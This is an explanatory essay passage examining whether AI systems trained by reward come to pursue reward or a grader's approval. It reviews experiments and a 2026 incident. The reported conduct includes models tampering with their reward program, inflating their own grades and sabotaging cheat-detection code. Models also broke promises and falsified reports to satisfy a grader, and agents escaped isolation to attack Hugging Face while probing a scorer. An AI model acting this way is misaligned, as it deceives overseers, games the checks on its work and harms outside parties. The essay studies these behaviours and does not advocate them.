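A robot that wants the inspector's approval has an external goal, distinct from both the gold and the counter, but not the one its builders intended. Its behaviour would show that a machine can have an external goal and that training by reward can easily produce the wrong one. Only the third robot clearly pursues its own reward counter, as Welch thought every such machine does.

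Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides the motives further. An AI might want a high reward for the current episode, strong reinforcement of each action, or deployment regardless of reward. The robot, for example, might want a good grade for the trip, a bigger training adjustment to reinforce each swing of the shovel, or another trip tomorrow. The essay calls AIs with any of these motives "fitness-seekers" and argues that the different kinds carry different risks.

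### A coin at the end of the level

An experiment with a video game tested the last column of the table. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The researchers then put it in random places.

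The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across ten training runs with different random starting points. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Even agents trained without such levels missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

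Another of their experiments shows that an agent can come to value a means for its own sake. In a maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys during training, so every key was useful. In the test, keys were twice as common as chests, but the agents still took detours to collect all the keys, which delayed their reward.

These results favour the view that an agent can learn from reward without reward becoming its goal. During training, the coin and running to the right both always came with reward, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn. The results are weaker evidence about whether an agent that could think about its reward would come to want it, because a CoinRun agent sees only the pixels of the game. Langosco and colleagues also accept that behaviour alone leaves some doubt about the goal. Their agents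 might have been heading for a tall wall, although further tests favoured the explanation that they were moving right.

Those further tests produced a result that is hard to reconcile with Welch's view. Each agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic is the part of such an agent most like Welch's internal measure. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic had learned to value a location, while the actor had learned to move in a direction. In agents of this kind, the critic helps to adjust the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates to choose a move. So an agent can contain a measure of how well it is doing without choosing its actions to raise that measure.

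### Language models that could change their own reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks in which increasingly serious cheating earned reward. In an early task, a model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the models a task that was not part of the training, in which a model could see and edit a program that it was told computed its reward.

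The models altered the program in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model that had not gone through the series never did so in 100,000 trials. So training a model to cheat in small ways can, very occasionally, lead it to tamper with its reward, even though it was never rewarded for tampering. But the models left their reward alone more than 99 per cent of the time, even though they could see the program and had already learned to cheat. This supports Turner's expectation that trained systems would not put their reward signal above everything else.

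It is weaker evidence about capable machines, because those models were far less able than today's. Some may not have understood what editing the program would do, so the low figure could reflect either ignorance or indifference.

Africa and Ting (2025) made tampering so easy that no model could fail to find it. They used REINFORCE to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. In the first condition, a model answered and received an outside score as its reward. In the second, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect its reward. In the third, its own grade was its reward.

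When an outside score set the reward for Llama's summaries, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the model's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 and accuracy fell to about 0.05. Some of this was ordinary overconfidence, because the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when their grades had no effect. They overrated them by about 0.92 when the grades counted. The effect was smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, and Mistral still got about three quarters of its sums right while inflating its grades.

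The training formula explains this result without any desire for reward, so the result does not directly confirm Welch. Training makes an output more likely when its reward is above a running average and less likely when its reward is below. If the average is 0.6, a grade of 1 counts as +0.4 and a grade of 0.5 as −0.1. High grades therefore become more common, even if nothing in the model represents the grade as its reward. Africa and Ting also prove that if an agent can always obtain the maximum reward by manipulating the measurement, and honest work always yields less reward, manipulation is the best policy. But their proof assumes that the agent maximises the reward it receives, and whether trained systems do this is the point in dispute.

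### How the same reward can teach different things

By 2025, cheating on programming tasks had become common in the training of commercial models. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it is rewarded for such cheating. They took a model that had not yet been trained by reinforcement learning and continued its training on text that included invented documents about ways to cheat. According to a summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the invented documents made up 1 per cent of this text. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones they knew a model could pass by cheating.

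At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that a model's hidden reasoning also described reward as the model's real aim. Turner warned that such remarks are weak evidence of a model's goals.

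In some training runs, researchers changed a few words in the instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time and earned the same rewards, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic now uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, in training Claude.

It is hard to see why a sentence in the instructions would make so much difference if models automatically came to pursue reward. The result fits the causal account better, because the same reward strengthened different ways of thinking. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may strengthen whatever in it breaks rules, while a model that cheats with permission is doing as it was told. The result also partly fits the view that goals are a kind of belief, since the model may be learning what sort of AI it is and acting accordingly.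 The experiment does not show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers selected the tasks and supplied the documents about cheating.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether models pursue the task itself or a high grade. The researchers worked at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever process scores the model's work, like the inspector in the gold example.

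The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described a grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no examples of such behaviour to imitate. The researchers could not simply tell a model what the grader wanted, because a capable model may not believe the statement, or may recognise it as a test and behave as it thinks the testers would like.

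At first the researchers changed beliefs about one party at a time, and the method failed. They had built a model that tried to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, and it also followed a preference that the documents ascribed to European law, because it reasoned that the leadership would support the law. Their solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style F and users prefer the opposite, while a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is:

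grader gap = rate of F when the grader prefers F − rate of F when the other party prefers F

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the users, and about 0 for one that ignores both.

The researchers applied this to four successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model became more likely to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When two of these other parties conflicted, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little.

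In one test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
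|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Even before reading any of the documents, the late version broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate in the table. This suggests that it already expected graders to reward finished work. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble only by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

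As in the experiments with spoiled food, behaviour changed before the model could learn from any new reward. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not explain a fall from 87 to 9 per cent. By the late stage of training, the model represented what its grader would reward and acted on it, even against the wishes of the company that built it.

This counts against the strongest form of the causal account, in which reward strengthens habits and the trained system has no thoughts about being graded. But it does not establish Welch's view, because the model followed its beliefs about an outside judge and had no opportunity to raise the recorded reward while failing that judge. Applied to the robot, the test separates the first row of the table from the second and third, but not the second from the third. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure cannot show whether a model values approval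 for its own sake or as a means to something else, for instance avoiding being changed by further training.

They checked the method on models whose motives they had reason to know. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified all three on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also supplied two models it had trained in an environment that rewarded cheating. On one style of programming, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Rewarding cheating can therefore make a model care more about graders in general,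 but the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

The evidence for a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The test also ranks only the parties it includes, so something it left out might have influenced the model more than the grader did.

Other evidence suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight in general, and notes that models sometimes use "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. However, a model could reason about its grader's preference and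 still do what the user asked.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model represents environments differently depending on how easily it could cheat in them. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affects what the model does, but it doesn't show that the model wants what it represents. The gold robot would also earn less if it could no longer represent the hill, whether or not it wanted the hill.

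### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

Something similar happened outside a designed experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

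Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks because of an unintended flaw in the test. An agent that wanted only to do the task could have reported that it was impossible. Trying to get a pass anyway fits a desire for the grade much better than a desire to do the task. The agents also went to great lengths to satisfy a check that they believed the scorer would make, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it. They were evidently guided by what they believed about the scorer and not by any score they had received.

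Some of the agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gain information for the group. Wanting a high grade for themselves would explain this only if they expected something in return. It is also hard to describe the agents as seeking the reward signal, because the scores came from an evaluation and a pass would not normally have changed their networks. They may not have known this, or they may have kept working in a way that had been rewarded in training.

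METR had to infer the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched. The findings are therefore better evidence of what these agents pursued than of what such models usually pursue.

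In a progress report covering a wider range of systems, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task "or appear to do so". Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. On a task that is hard but possible, an agent that aims to do the work and an agent that aims only to get a passing grade may overreach in the same way. An impossible task distinguishes them, because only the second agent has a reason to fake a pass.
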